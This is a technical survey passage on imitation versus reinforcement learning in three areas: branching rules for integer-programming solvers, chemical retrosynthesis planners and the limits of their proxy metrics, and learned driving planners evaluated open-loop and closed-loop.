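A fast copy of strong branching would seem to offer small trees without the long computation. Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained one by behaviour cloning. They represented each problem as a graph with a node for each variable and constraint, and a link wherever a variable appears in a constraint. The network passes information from the variables to the constraints and back, then gives each candidate variable a probability. For each of four problem families, they recorded 100,000 strong-branching decisions and trained the network on them with the log-likelihood loss.

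The clone's first choice had the top strong-branching score in 56.5% to 71.2% of test decisions, depending on the problem family. The table shows average solving times and tree sizes for set covering, where the task is to cover every item using sets with the lowest total weight. The clone trained only on easy-size problems. Each rule had 100 runs per size, with a limit of one hour per run.

| Size | Strong branching | SCIP's default rule | Clone |
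|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17.3 s, 17 nodes | 9.0 s, 54 nodes | 6.6 s, 134 nodes |
| Medium | 411 s, 171 nodes | 60 s, 1,741 nodes | 42 s, 1,450 nodes |
| Hard | none solved | 1,677 s, 65 solved | 1,490 s, 70 solved |

This was the first learned rule to beat the expert-designed rules of a full solver on large problems. It did less well on maximum independent set (choosing points in a network with no links between them), where it solved 82 of the 100 medium runs and SCIP's default rule solved all 100. Gasse and colleagues also found that larger neural networks made slightly better choices but took longer overall, as AlphaGo's largest policy network did.

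### A short-sighted expert

Strong branching makes the wrong choice in the small example above. Splitting on $x$ lowers the bound by 5.25 on one side and 0.25 on the other, for a score of 1.31. Splitting on $y$ lowers it by 0.75 and 1.15, for a score of 0.86. Strong branching therefore picks $x$ and builds five nodes instead of three. The large immediate fall raises the score for $x$, but the score doesn't account for the split on $y$ that is still needed afterwards.

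The loss grows quickly when a problem contains many such choices. Cheng and Basu join $m$ independent copies of the example into one problem and prove that strong branching then builds at least $1 + 6(2^{\lfloor m/9 \rfloor} - 1)$ nodes. Splitting on $y$ first needs at most $4m + 1$, because $y = 0$ settles a copy and $y = 1$ leaves it with no whole-number solution. With 180 copies, strong branching, and therefore a perfect clone of it, would build at least 6,291,451 nodes, while splitting on $y$ first would need at most 721.

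The same construction shows a similar problem with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional points without removing any whole-number solution. Learned rules for choosing cuts are often trained on the immediate fall in the bound. Adding the cut $13x + 10y \le 14$ to a looser version of the problem lowers the bound by 1.15 per copy. Another cut lowers it by only 0.15, but strong branching then needs at most $2m + 1$ nodes.

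Dey and colleagues had already found problems with $2n$ variables where strong branching needs at least $2^{n+1} - 1$ nodes and another tree needs at most $4n + 1$. That result is weaker evidence against strong branching in particular, because the small tree splits on variables that already have whole-number values. Every rule that splits only on fractional variables, as solvers normally do, fails on those problems.

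Dey and colleagues' experiments were much more favourable to strong branching. They computed the smallest possible tree for ten kinds of problem with up to 20 yes-or-no variables. For every kind, strong branching's trees were on average less than twice that size. In one set of production-planning problems, the best trees averaged 111.5 nodes, strong branching 131.1 and random choices 651.6. The gap was larger in a portfolio problem, with 97.4 nodes for the best trees and 171.1 for strong branching. Dey and colleagues warn that these ratios may not hold for larger problems, which are too big for their exact method.

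Short-sightedness seems to do more harm when the formulas are not linear. *Learning in Spatial Branching* (González-Rodríguez, Gómez-Casares and colleagues, 2024) compared two ideal learners on problems with polynomial formulas. One always chose the variable that most improved the bound at the current node, as a perfect clone of strong branching would. The other chose the best of six simple rules for each problem and used it throughout. The second did better, which the researchers attribute to the first learner's focus on the current node. Both are upper limits on what learning could achieve, and the second requires knowing in advance which rule will work best.

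### Side effects that a clone cannot copy

In the table above, strong branching solved the easy set-covering problems with 17 nodes and the clone needed 134. Most of the difference comes from information that the solver gains when strong branching solves its trial problems, rather than from the clone's mistakes. If the trial with $y = 1$ has no solution, for example, the solver can set $y = 0$ immediately without a split. In the small example, this happens after strong branching has split on $x$, and it cuts the tree from five nodes to three. A clone that makes the same choices without solving the trial problems still builds five nodes. González-Rodríguez and colleagues credit this point to Gamrath and Schubert, who argued in 2018 that it makes ordinary node counts unfair to any imitator.

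In *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026) ran strong branching with these side effects switched off. They used the same problem generators as Gasse and colleagues and trained the same kind of network. The table shows their tree sizes for the smallest problems beside the earlier results.

| Problem family | Strong branching, 2019 | Clone, 2019 | Strong branching without side effects, 2026 | Clone, 2026 |
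|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 17 | 134 | 123 | 137 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 6 | 70 | 61 | 71 |
| Facility location | 14 | 107 | 86 | 107 |
| Maximum independent set | 7 | 43 | 44 | 44 |

The two studies used different versions of SCIP, but their clones' results are so similar that the comparison seems fair. Without the side effects, strong branching's advantage shrinks to between zero and about 20%. Even copying its choices perfectly would only reduce the clone's set-covering trees from 137 nodes to about 123, so more demonstrations or more accurate imitation can't recover the original advantage.

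Bayramoğlu and colleagues also trained much simpler models, with less than 4% of the network's parameters. On set covering, the larger version of these models matched strong branching in 57.8% of decisions, compared with 62.4% for the network, and built larger trees (161 nodes). It still solved the small problems faster, in 3.7 seconds, while the network took 4.4 seconds on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the network took 7.3 seconds, which was slower than SCIP's default rule at 6.7 seconds.

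### How small errors can multiply

A clone can also perform badly on problems where strong branching does well. Cheng and Basu prove that for every $n \ge 3$ and every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a problem and a scoring rule whose scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the strong-branching scores for every candidate, at every node that either rule visits. On that problem, strong branching builds at most $2n + 1$ nodes, while the other rule builds at least $2^{n+1} - 1$. For $n = 20$, that is at most 41 nodes against at least 2,097,151.

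The problem consists of $n$ independent blocks, each with one good variable to split on and several poor ones. Splitting on the good variable settles the block on one side and lowers the bound on the other far enough for the solver to prune it, so each block adds two nodes. Splitting on a poor variable lowers both bounds too little to prune either side. The solver must then process all the remaining blocks twice, so $n$ poor splits along every path produce a full binary tree.

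The rule picks the variable with the highest score, so an arbitrarily small error can change its choice only if the top scores are nearly equal. Cheng and Basu's proof makes the scores exactly equal by shrinking the objective until every fall in the bound is smaller than $\eta$, so that every candidate scores $\eta^2$. Strong branching then picks the good variable only because it comes first in the list. A rule that adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the score of a poor variable picks that variable instead. The same exponential gap appears in a related result, where the two rules give identical scores and differ only in how they break ties.

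So in this theorem, the expert's scores contain no information about which choice is better, and the expert builds a small tree by luck. The scale is also unusual, since the relaxed value of the whole problem would be about 0.00001 with $\eta = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 20$. Uninformative scores do occur in practice, though. González-Rodríguez and colleagues quote a warning from Scavuzzo and colleagues' survey that strong branching is not a reliable expert when splits leave the bound unchanged.

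Cheng and Basu's other main result on branching does not need close scores. It uses the same blocks without shrinking the objective, so for $n = 20$ the good variable scores 987 and the poor one 9. They count how often a policy disagrees with strong branching at the nodes that strong branching itself visits. With $k$ disagreements, the policy's tree can have at least

$$2^{k+1} \cdot \frac{n}{7}$$

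nodes, while strong branching still needs $2n + 1$. Suppose there are 100 blocks and the policy disagrees on 10 of the expert's 100 decisions. Its imitation accuracy is 90%, but it builds at least 29,258 nodes instead of 201. The usual quadratic bound on accumulated errors doesn't cover this, because here each error makes the episode itself longer.

The count of 10 disagreements leaves out most of the policy's errors. The policy makes 1,023 wrong choices in its own tree, and strong branching visits only one of those nodes, the starting node. A test on the expert's decisions would therefore miss the other 1,022. Nine of the 10 counted disagreements are at nodes that the policy never reaches when it runs by itself. If we instead count disagreements at every node of the policy's own tree, the growth that Cheng and Basu prove is only proportional to that count.

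These are worst-case constructions, and Cheng and Basu say they are no reason to abandon strong branching or its clones. Ordinary problems behave very differently. In Bayramoğlu and colleagues' tests, the network disagreed with strong branching on more than a third of set-covering decisions, but its trees were only about 11% larger. Most of those disagreements must have added very little to the size of the trees. The theorems show that imitation accuracy alone can't guarantee the same result for a new family of problems. Cheng and Basu suggest testing a learned rule by slightly changing its scores, breaking ties differently and forcing a few different decisions, then checking how much the trees grow.

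### Learning from tree size

Reinforcement learning can train a branching rule on the size of the finished tree instead of on strong-branching scores. In Etheve, Alès and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Variable Selection in a Branch and Bound Algorithm*, the value of a node is the number of nodes in the subtree below it, counting the node itself:

$$V(\text{node}) = 1 + V(\text{first child}) + V(\text{second child})$$

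The aim is to minimise this number. In the small example, splitting on $y$ gives $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ and splitting on $x$ gives $1 + 1 + 3 = 5$, so a learner with accurate values chooses $y$. The late outcome passes back up the tree, just as a final reward passes back through an episode in value backup.

However, the size of a subtree depends on what the solver has already found elsewhere. After the split on $x$, the side with $x = 0$ takes one node if the solver has already found the solution worth 6. If the solver explores that side first, that side takes three nodes and the whole tree has seven. Etheve and colleagues solve this with depth-first search, which finishes one subtree before starting the next. A finished subtree always yields its best solution, however the solver branched inside it, so choices in one subtree can't affect the size of later ones. They prove that, with this search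 order, making every subtree as small as possible gives the smallest whole tree, and that this fails in general for other search orders.

They trained a network from scratch on two planning problems from the French electricity company EDF, one for a small local grid and one for a chain of hydroelectric plants. On both, the network built smaller trees than strong branching and performed similarly to or better than CPLEX's default rule. CPLEX was not at full strength, because it ran with depth-first search and without its usual simplifications and cuts. The problems were also easy, with 54 and 96 yes-or-no variables. On harder ones, an untrained network builds trees so large that training becomes impractical. Gasse and colleagues had chosen imitation partly because episodes are longest when the policy is worst.

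In 2022, Scavuzzo and others turned the idea into a general framework called the tree Markov decision process, in which each decision leads to two next states instead of one. As *TreeDQN* (2023) explains, a reward of −1 per step then makes the value equal to minus the tree size. The framework makes it easier to tell how much each decision added to the tree, because a split is credited only with the subtree below it, not with everything the solver does later. Also in 2022, Parsonson and others found that depth-first search badly slowed the solver, so they trained with better search orders and gave up the guarantee.

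*A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole unfinished tree as the state and gives a reward of −2 for every split, since each adds two nodes. This makes branching an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so standard methods apply, including updates that cover several splits at once. After three splits, the real search has four unfinished nodes, while the earlier framework expands every branch three levels down and can count eight. On four standard sets of problems, the new method beat earlier reinforcement-learning agents and came closer to Gasse and colleagues' clone, which still performed better.

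This fits the other evidence. If strong branching usually produces a tree within a factor of two of the best one, a copy of it starts out strong and leaves limited room for improvement, while a learner that starts from scratch has to discover good branching through very long episodes. Strang and colleagues' method also relies on depth-first search to learn from subtrees, which may explain part of the gap. Bayramoğlu and colleagues mention an exception, a 2020 method by Sun and others that used evolutionary reinforcement learning and often had the best solving times in its tests.

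One way to avoid the slow start is to imitate first and optimise afterwards. Huang and colleagues conclude from their survey that reinforcement learning can beat the expert if it starts from an imitating policy and gets enough training. *SORREL* (2024) first applies offline reinforcement learning to decisions from existing rules, which makes it less dependent on the quality of those rules. It then trains on new problems and imitates its own best past runs.

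Zhang, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Exact Combinatorial Optimization*, also start from a clone of strong branching, and report results comparable to or better than imitation alone. Their reward for each split is the smaller of the two immediate improvements in the bound. The method looks further ahead than strong branching because it adds up these rewards over later splits, but it still optimises progress on the bound rather than the size of the tree.

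## Chemical synthesis: predicting single reactions and finding whole routes

In synthesis planning, the learned model determines which routes the search can find, and the only certain way to check a route is to run its reactions in a laboratory. A poor branching rule in integer programming, by contrast, slows the solver but does not stop it from reaching the right answer.

Chemists often plan a synthesis backwards, which they call retrosynthesis. They start from the target molecule, think of a reaction that would produce it, and treat each of its ingredients (reactants) as a new target. They stop when they can buy everything that remains. The plan, called a route, is a tree because most reactions need two or more reactants. A route fails if even one reactant can't be made or bought, so the reward comes only at the end.

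Most planning programs have two parts. A single-step model proposes sets of reactants for a given molecule, and a search algorithm chains the proposals together. The single-step model is usually a behaviour clone, trained to reproduce the reactants recorded in databases of published reactions, many of them from patents.

### How the single-step model limits the search

A widely used search algorithm, Retro\*, works as follows:

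1. Pick an unsolved molecule on the partial route with the lowest cost.
2. Call the single-step model once and add its proposals to the tree, typically the 50 it rates most probable.
3. Mark a molecule as solved if it is for sale, or if one of the reactions that make it has only solved reactants.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The search scores a route by summing $-\log p$ over its reactions, where $p$ is the probability that the single-step model gives each one, and it prefers lower sums. A route of two reactions with probability 0.5 each has a sum of 1.39, and a single reaction with probability 0.2 has a sum of 1.61, so the search prefers the two-step route. The full algorithm adds a learned estimate of the sum for the steps still needed, but many studies leave it out. In those studies, the cloned single-step model both supplies the candidates and ranks them.

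The search can't use a reaction that the model leaves out of its top 50 proposals, however long it runs. *Models Matter* (Torren-Peraire, Hassen and colleagues, 2023) tested four single-step models on a standard set of 50,000 reactions. The two best models included the recorded reactants in their top 50 for over 93% of products, and the other two for at most 77%. If the chance were the same and independent at every step, all the reactions in a particular five-step route would be available about 70% of the time at a 93% rate and 27% of the time at a 77% rate. Most molecules can be made in several ways, though, so a planner can succeed without finding that particular route.

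### One recorded answer

The usual test of a single-step model is top-$n$ accuracy, the share of products for which the recorded reactants are among the model's first $n$ proposals. But a database typically lists only one or a few of the ways to make a product. Suppose two sets of reactants both work and chemists use the first 60% of the time. A model that always ranks the first set highest gets a top-1 accuracy of 60%, even though all its proposals are valid.

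Training has the same problem, because raising the probability of the recorded reactants leaves less for alternatives, including ones that would work. In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked organic chemists to rank anonymised proposals for 131 randomly chosen products by how feasible they looked. The chemists preferred the model's reactants to the recorded ones in 71.8% of comparisons. They judged the reactions without testing them, but their preferences suggest that many answers counted as wrong are reasonable.

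### Similar accuracy, different success

Torren-Peraire and colleagues compared their four models inside the same planner. Three choose from a list of templates, which are patterns of bond changes extracted from recorded reactions. AZF is the simple default model of the open-source planner AiZynthFinder. LocalRetro uses smaller templates that describe only the atoms and bonds that change, and MHNreact matches molecules to templates by similarity. The fourth model, Chemformer, has no templates and writes the reactants as text.

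The researchers trained the models on the same set of about 1.2 million patent reactions. Their single-step accuracies differed by at most 4.6 percentage points at any list length from 1 to 50. Each model then proposed reactions for Retro\*, which ran without its learned cost estimate on 10,000 drug-like target molecules. The search could run for up to 200 iterations or 8 hours per target, with one model call per iteration. A target counted as solved if the planner found a route of up to seven steps that started from compounds in a set of 17.4 million purchasable ones.

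| Single-step model | Targets solved | Solved routes per target | Search time per target | Model calls per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZF | 66.3% | 83.5 | 163 s | 200 |
| LocalRetro | 86.0% | 324 | 1,218 s | 200 |
| Chemformer | 94.1% | 463 | 28,809 s | 147 |
| MHNreact | 64.6% | 215 | 28,839 s | 169 |

Models with nearly equal accuracy on single reactions therefore differed by almost 30 points in targets solved. Speed explains part of this gap, since Chemformer and MHNreact used up the 8 hours before reaching 200 calls, and MHNreact might have solved more targets with extra time. But AZF and LocalRetro made the same number of calls and still differed by about 20 points, and Chemformer solved the most targets with the fewest calls. Much of the gap must come from the reactions the models propose other than the recorded one.

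*Mind the Retrosynthesis Gap* (Hassen, Genheden and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, shows the effect of speed more directly. The researchers ran Retro\* with a limit of 30 minutes and then 8 hours. With the longer limit, Chemformer's average number of calls rose from 14 to 134, and the share of targets it solved rose from 53.4% to 65.6%. LocalRetro had already finished its search within 30 minutes and stayed at 80.6%. Chemformer had the best top-1 accuracy of the four models and the worst top-50 accuracy. The models' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by targets solved at any list length tested.

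Training on more data can raise a model's accuracy but reduce the share of targets it solves. Torren-Peraire and colleagues also trained the models on 18.7 million reactions from the drug company AstraZeneca. Chemformer's top-50 accuracy reached 83.1%, 27.3 points ahead of the next model, but it solved 90.9% of targets, compared with 94.5% when trained on a sample of one million of the same reactions. The model trained on more data ran more slowly, averaging 75 calls per target instead of 108.

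### What "solved" leaves out

The number of targets solved is a better basis for choosing models than single-step accuracy, but it is also a proxy. A target counts as solved if its route starts from ingredients that are for sale, whether or not the reactions would work. Torren-Peraire and colleagues therefore ran the same planner on 10,000 molecules with known routes from patents, which they had kept out of the training data.

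| Single-step model | Targets solved | Known route among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AZF | 97.1% | 61.8% |
| MHNreact | 91.1% | 39.7% |
| LocalRetro | 98.9% | 36.1% |
| Chemformer | 99.7% | 11.9% |

Chemformer had the highest success rate but recovered the fewest known routes, while the simple baseline recovered the most. Chemformer returned more routes than the others, an average of 524 per target, so some known routes may have been further down its list. Its recovery improved as the researchers checked more of the list, but stayed below AZF's even in the top 1,000.

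A patent records one way to make a molecule, and a planner that finds a better way fails this test, so these figures don't show that 88% of Chemformer's answers were chemically wrong. But there are other reasons to doubt its routes. On the drug-like targets, it proposed single-step routes from purchasable compounds more often than the other models, and some of its reactions combined four or more reactants, which is unusual. Templates restrict a model to recorded kinds of reaction, while a model that writes reactants freely can skip necessary steps. Torren-Peraire and colleagues think this may explain the difference, though they had no direct test of whether the reactions would work.

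*Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (Morgunov and Batista, 2025) gives examples of invalid routes that count as solved. In one, the planner with the highest success rate in the paper's comparison combined seven reactants in a single implausible step. It had learned this from bad data, since the benchmark's own reference route contains the same step. A newer model that avoided the step found no route and counted as a failure. In other "solved" routes, no reactant supplied the atoms for part of the product.

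Their results also suggest that searching longer can improve the proxy while recovering fewer known routes. They ran two AiZynthFinder search methods on two sets of targets, with 100 and then 500 iterations. In all four comparisons, the longer search solved slightly more targets but had fewer known routes in its top 10. With one method, for example, the share of targets solved rose from 98.8% to 99.4%, while recovery of known routes fell from 27.5% to 23.8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so each comparison is weak evidence on its own, but one would expect this pattern from a search that stops at purchasable ingredients.

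Planners also recover known routes less often as the routes get longer. On one set of targets, AiZynthFinder's tree search recovered 75% of two-step routes but 15% of five-step routes. DirectMultiStep, a model that writes out a whole route without searching, fell only from 75% to 52.5%. Morgunov is the main developer of DirectMultiStep, and the two researchers released their data so that others can check the comparison. They also note that longer routes allow more valid alternatives, so a low score could mean that the search failed or that it found a different working route.

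### Retraining on routes the search found

One remedy is to let the search teach the single-step model, as in Go. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Improved Retrosynthetic Planning*, repeated four steps three times:

1. Search for routes to molecules from a set of about 300,000 training targets, and collect the reactions in the successful routes.
2. Discard any reaction to which a frozen copy of the original clone gives a probability of 0.8 or less.
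3. Create extra examples with a forward model, which predicts the product of a given set of reactants.
4. Train the single-step model to imitate the remaining reactions and the extra examples.

On 190 difficult test molecules, with a limit of 500 model calls, the planner's success rate rose from 79.5% to 96.3%. The best earlier planner reached 86.8% using a learned cost estimate. Top-1 accuracy on recorded reactions fell only slightly, from 44.5% to 44.0%. This fits the evidence that single-step accuracy poorly predicts success at finding routes.

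Retraining mostly made the search faster by giving useful reactions a higher probability. With 5,000 calls, the lead over the best earlier planner shrank to 2.1 points, so the original clone's proposals already contained routes to most of the targets.

The reward is still the old proxy of whether a route ends in purchasable compounds. The filter in step 2 adds a check on realism, but that check relies on the original clone's probabilities. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most one set of reactants per molecule can exceed 0.8, so the filter also discards valid alternatives when the clone splits its probability between them. Even so, the filter was worth having. In a single round without the extra examples, removing it cut top-1 accuracy from 44.5% to 41.0% and success within 500 calls from 92.0% to 83.6%. Success within 50 calls rose from 47.7% to 54.3%, so the unfiltered model found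 some routes faster but missed more of the difficult ones.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Retrosynthetic Planning with Dual Value Networks*, used two value functions to guide the search that produces the training examples. One estimates the probability that the planner can trace a molecule back to purchasable compounds, and the other estimates the cost of the reactions if it can. A reaction needs all its reactants, so its chance of success $R$ is the product of their probabilities, while its cost $Q$ is its own cost plus the sum of theirs. The search prefers reactions with a low value of

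$$U = R\,Q + (1 - R)\,c_{\text{dead}}$$

Suppose the search assigns a penalty of 0.1 to each reaction and a penalty $c_{\text{dead}}$ of 5 to a dead end. One reaction needs two molecules, each of which takes two more reactions to make and has a 90% chance of success. The chance that both succeed, $R$, is 0.81, the total penalty for the reactions, $Q$, is 0.5, and the expected penalty, $U$, is about 1.36. Another reaction needs one purchasable compound and one molecule that takes six more reactions to make and has a 95% chance of success. Its $U$ is lower, at about 0.92, so the search chooses it even though its route is longer.

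The single-step model then imitates the lowest-cost successful reaction found for each molecule. One branch, a frozen copy of the original clone, chooses the 50 candidates, and a second, trainable branch reorders them. With this model, Retro\*'s success rate on the 190 test molecules rose from 85.8% to 98.95%. On molecules that every method solved, its average route shortened from 5.76 reactions to 4.83. On a harder set of 1,000 molecules, the number solved rose from 95 to 269. Since the new model only reordered the clone's candidates, much of the original shortfall came from poor ranking.

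Liu and colleagues reward routes for being short as well as for reaching purchasable compounds. Shorter routes are usually cheaper and lose less material, but a short route with an impossible reaction also scores well. The researchers warn that reinforcement learning could exploit errors in the single-step model. They inspected some routes and judged them about as plausible as those from the original behaviour-cloned model. Keeping the set of candidate reactions fixed limits this exploitation, but it also prevents the model from learning to propose reactions outside that set.

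### Training a model on whole routes

Newer methods train a language model to write the whole route, without a separate single-step model. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, March 2026) introduced one such model, ReTriP. It first learns to imitate recorded routes, and then to imitate explanations of those routes written by a larger language model. Reinforcement learning then rewards routes based on their starting ingredients and their depth, the number of reactions on the longest path.

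A route in the correct format earns 0.5. If its ingredients exactly match a recorded set for the target, it earns another 1.5, minus up to 1.0 for extra depth and badly written molecules. Otherwise it earns another $0.5J$, where $J$ is the number of ingredients it shares with the closest recorded set, divided by the number of distinct ingredients across both sets. An exact match that is two steps deeper than the recorded route loses 0.4, for a total of 1.6. A route with $J = 0.5$ earns 0.75. A valid route from entirely different ingredients earns 0.5, the same as a useless one in the correct format.

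So the reward scores the whole route but still penalises valid alternatives unless they are in the database. It also doesn't test whether the reactions in between would work. ReTriP's benchmark, RetroBench, uses almost the same criterion. It counts a route as correct if its ingredients match a recorded set and it is no deeper than the reference. ReTriP's top-1 accuracy was 45.5%, 3.4 percentage points above the previous best. For routes at least five reactions deep, it stayed at about 40%, while the accuracy of older search-based planners fell.

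Reinforcement learning accounts for only a small part of this result. In Zuo and colleagues' tests of each component, it raised accuracy from 33.9% to 36.6%. Choosing a good way to write the target molecule as text added 3.1 points, and voting among the answers produced from 16 text versions of the molecule raised accuracy from 39.7% to 45.5%. Without the vote, ReTriP would have scored below the previous best method.

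The gain was much larger for Solvent, a model with 8 billion parameters released in October 2026 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Solvent*, 2026). Solvent proposes a route, checks which ingredients are in stock and revises the route, with up to five turns. Most of its reward depends on a single test, which requires every ingredient to be in stock and every reaction to pass an automatic check that it is plausible and that the reactants account for the atoms in the product. A route can pass this test without matching a recorded one. The final stage of reinforcement learning raised average success across four benchmarks from 29.2% to 61.9%.

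This reward addresses two faults of the earlier ones by giving credit to new routes and assessing the reactions as well as the ingredients. But the same automatic check defines success in both training and testing, so if the model learns to exploit errors in the check, the test score won't show it. Wang and colleagues say that such checks can't establish whether a reaction works in practice, how much product it yields or whether it is safe.

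### Checking reactions forwards

Lan and colleagues' method, RetroRLFF, also from October 2026, applies reinforcement learning to the single-step model. For each set of reactants the model proposes, a frozen forward model predicts the product. The proposal earns a reward if this product matches the target, even when the reactants differ from the recorded ones. Forward prediction is generally easier because a set of reactants tends to have one main product, while a product can have many possible sets of reactants. The reward also includes a term for matching the recorded reactants, so that the single-step model doesn't forget known reactions.

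The share of top proposals that passed the forward check rose from 83.1% to 90.1%, while top-1 accuracy on recorded reactions stayed about the same (57.5% before, 57.9% after). The method therefore reduces the penalty on valid alternatives without losing accuracy on known reactions. But the forward model is also a proxy, and Lan and colleagues used the same one for training and scoring, so some of the gain could come from learning its mistakes. The chemists' rankings provide a separate check. The chemists preferred RetroRLFF's proposals to the recorded reactants and, in 67.9% of comparisons, to those of EditRetro, another single-step model. This supports the quality of the proposals but doesn't isolate the effect of the forward reward, because the two models differ in other ways.

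RetroRLFF still optimises only one step at a time. Its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can buy or make the reactants, so a perfect score would not guarantee even one complete route. Torren-Peraire and colleagues add that forward checks of this kind usually leave out the solvents, catalysts and temperatures that a reaction needs.

The true objective is a route that works in the laboratory, which is uncertain even when each reaction is likely to succeed. If each of five reactions has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole route has a 59% chance. A second route with the same odds and no shared reactions raises the chance that at least one works to 83%. *SureRoute* (2026) describes Retro-fallback, a planner by Tripp and others that treats feasibility as uncertain and aims for routes that will work in the laboratory. Errors in its feasibility estimates would still lead the planner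 to poor routes, as errors in any other scorer would.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ChemBART*, tested their planner's proposals in the laboratory. They trained a language model on recorded reactions, then trained it to guide a tree search, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. The experiments confirmed routes that were shorter than published ones and had yields more than 20% better. Experiments are too slow to score the thousands of routes that reinforcement learning needs, but they can catch errors that every computed reward misses. Wang and colleagues propose connecting planners to automated laboratories, so that measured results can guide later routes.

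## Driving: matching human trajectories and driving well

Driving models, like synthesis planners, learn from examples that each show one choice where several would work. But their results are easier to check because a simulator can run thousands of drives, so researchers can measure both how closely a model imitates people and how well it drives.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Most learned driving planners imitate people. The model receives information about the road, the traffic and the car's own motion, and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the next few seconds. Training brings this trajectory close to the path the human driver took.

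An open-loop test also measures how far the planner's proposed trajectory is from the human path, but on new recordings. The recording continues regardless of what the planner proposes. The usual measure is displacement error, the average distance between planned and recorded positions.

In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car. The simulator executes the start of each plan, and the planner then makes a new plan from wherever the car ends up. Because later plans start from states that earlier plans produced, small errors can accumulate, as in the earlier bound for cloning.

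Displacement error is a proxy for driving quality, and it can rank an unsafe plan above a safe one. Suppose the human driver stayed in the left lane. A plan that moves to an empty right lane 3.5 metres away is safe, but its error is 3.5 metres once the car is in that lane. Another plan strays half a metre from the human path and clips a parked car, yet its error is only half a metre.

### A good imitator and a good driver

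In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) showed how much results on the two tests can differ. They tested planners on 1,118 fifteen-second scenarios in nuPlan, a dataset and simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving.

Both nuPlan scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score depends on errors in position and heading over 8 seconds. The closed-loop score combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, then applies penalties that usually reduce a scenario's score to zero after an at-fault collision. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react by following simple rules.

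The imitation planner, PDM-Open, was a small network that received only the car's recent motion and the centreline of its route. It had no information about other vehicles. The rule-based planner was the Intelligent Driver Model, published in 2000, which follows the centreline and sets the car's acceleration by

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

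Here $v$ is the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. The constant $a$ sets the maximum acceleration, and $\delta$ sets how acceleration decreases near the target speed. On an empty road, the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term cancels all acceleration.

A third planner, PDM-Closed, adds a search:

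1. It creates 15 proposals by running the rule-based driver at five target speeds and three positions across the lane.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It simulates each proposal for 4 seconds, including the errors that the car's controller would make.
4. It scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best proposal. If even that one would lead to a collision within 2 seconds, it brakes hard.

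| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (imitation) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (15 scored proposals) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open matched the human path better than every other learned planner in the comparison, even though it received no information about other traffic. In one closed-loop example, its small errors fed into its next plans until the car left the road. The rule-based planner stayed on the road in the same scenario, although it scored very poorly in open loop because it chose a different lane from the human.

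Adjusting a single planner can also move the scores in opposite directions. When Dauner and colleagues cut the rule-based planner's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, and its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54.

PDM-Closed scored 15 to 17 points higher than the single rule-based driver by comparing varied proposals. With reacting traffic, its score fell from 92 to 89 when the proposals did not vary in position, and to 88 when they did not vary in speed.

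### The imitation target was not too short

PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's plan and corrects only the part more than 2 seconds ahead, using a network trained to match the human path. The simulator's controller uses only the first 2 seconds, and the planner replaces the plan before the car reaches the corrected part. The corrections double the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but don't change how the car drives.

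When the network corrects the whole plan, the open-loop score rises slightly further, to 87, but the closed-loop score with reacting traffic falls from 92 to 58. Starting the corrections at 3 seconds instead of 2 leaves the closed-loop score at 92 but lowers the open-loop score to 72.

Unlike the one-step labels in the quick/invest example, the imitation target here covers 8 seconds. The controller uses only 2 seconds of the plan, and PDM-Closed simulates 4. Extending the target would not solve the problem, because it measures closeness to one person's path instead of safe progress. Dauner and colleagues instead suggest restricting tests of imitation to roughly the first 2 seconds.

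### Better imitation can drive much better

Part of PDM-Open's poor driving came from its design. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) built PlanTF, a planner that learns only by imitation. On the same set of scenario types, it scored 89 in open-loop tests, and in closed-loop tests it scored 85 with replayed traffic and 77 with reacting traffic. It was level with or above the Intelligent Driver Model, but well below PDM-Closed.

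Much of the improvement came from giving the model less information about the car's own motion. Versions that received the car's past motion scored about 90 open-loop but at most 61 closed-loop with replayed traffic. A version that received only the car's current position and heading scored 81 open-loop and 86 closed-loop. A car that has been slowing will probably keep slowing, so a model can predict a recording well by continuing the recent motion, without learning why the driver braked. When the model drives, the recent motion comes from its own earlier outputs instead of a human driver's decisions.

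PlanTF receives the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle, but training hides each of them at random so the model can't rely on them. Training also shifts the car slightly off its recorded position while keeping the human's path as the target, which teaches the model to return to that path. For the version given only position and heading, these shifts raised the closed-loop score from 72 to 86 when the input coordinates moved with the car, but only to 74 when they didn't.

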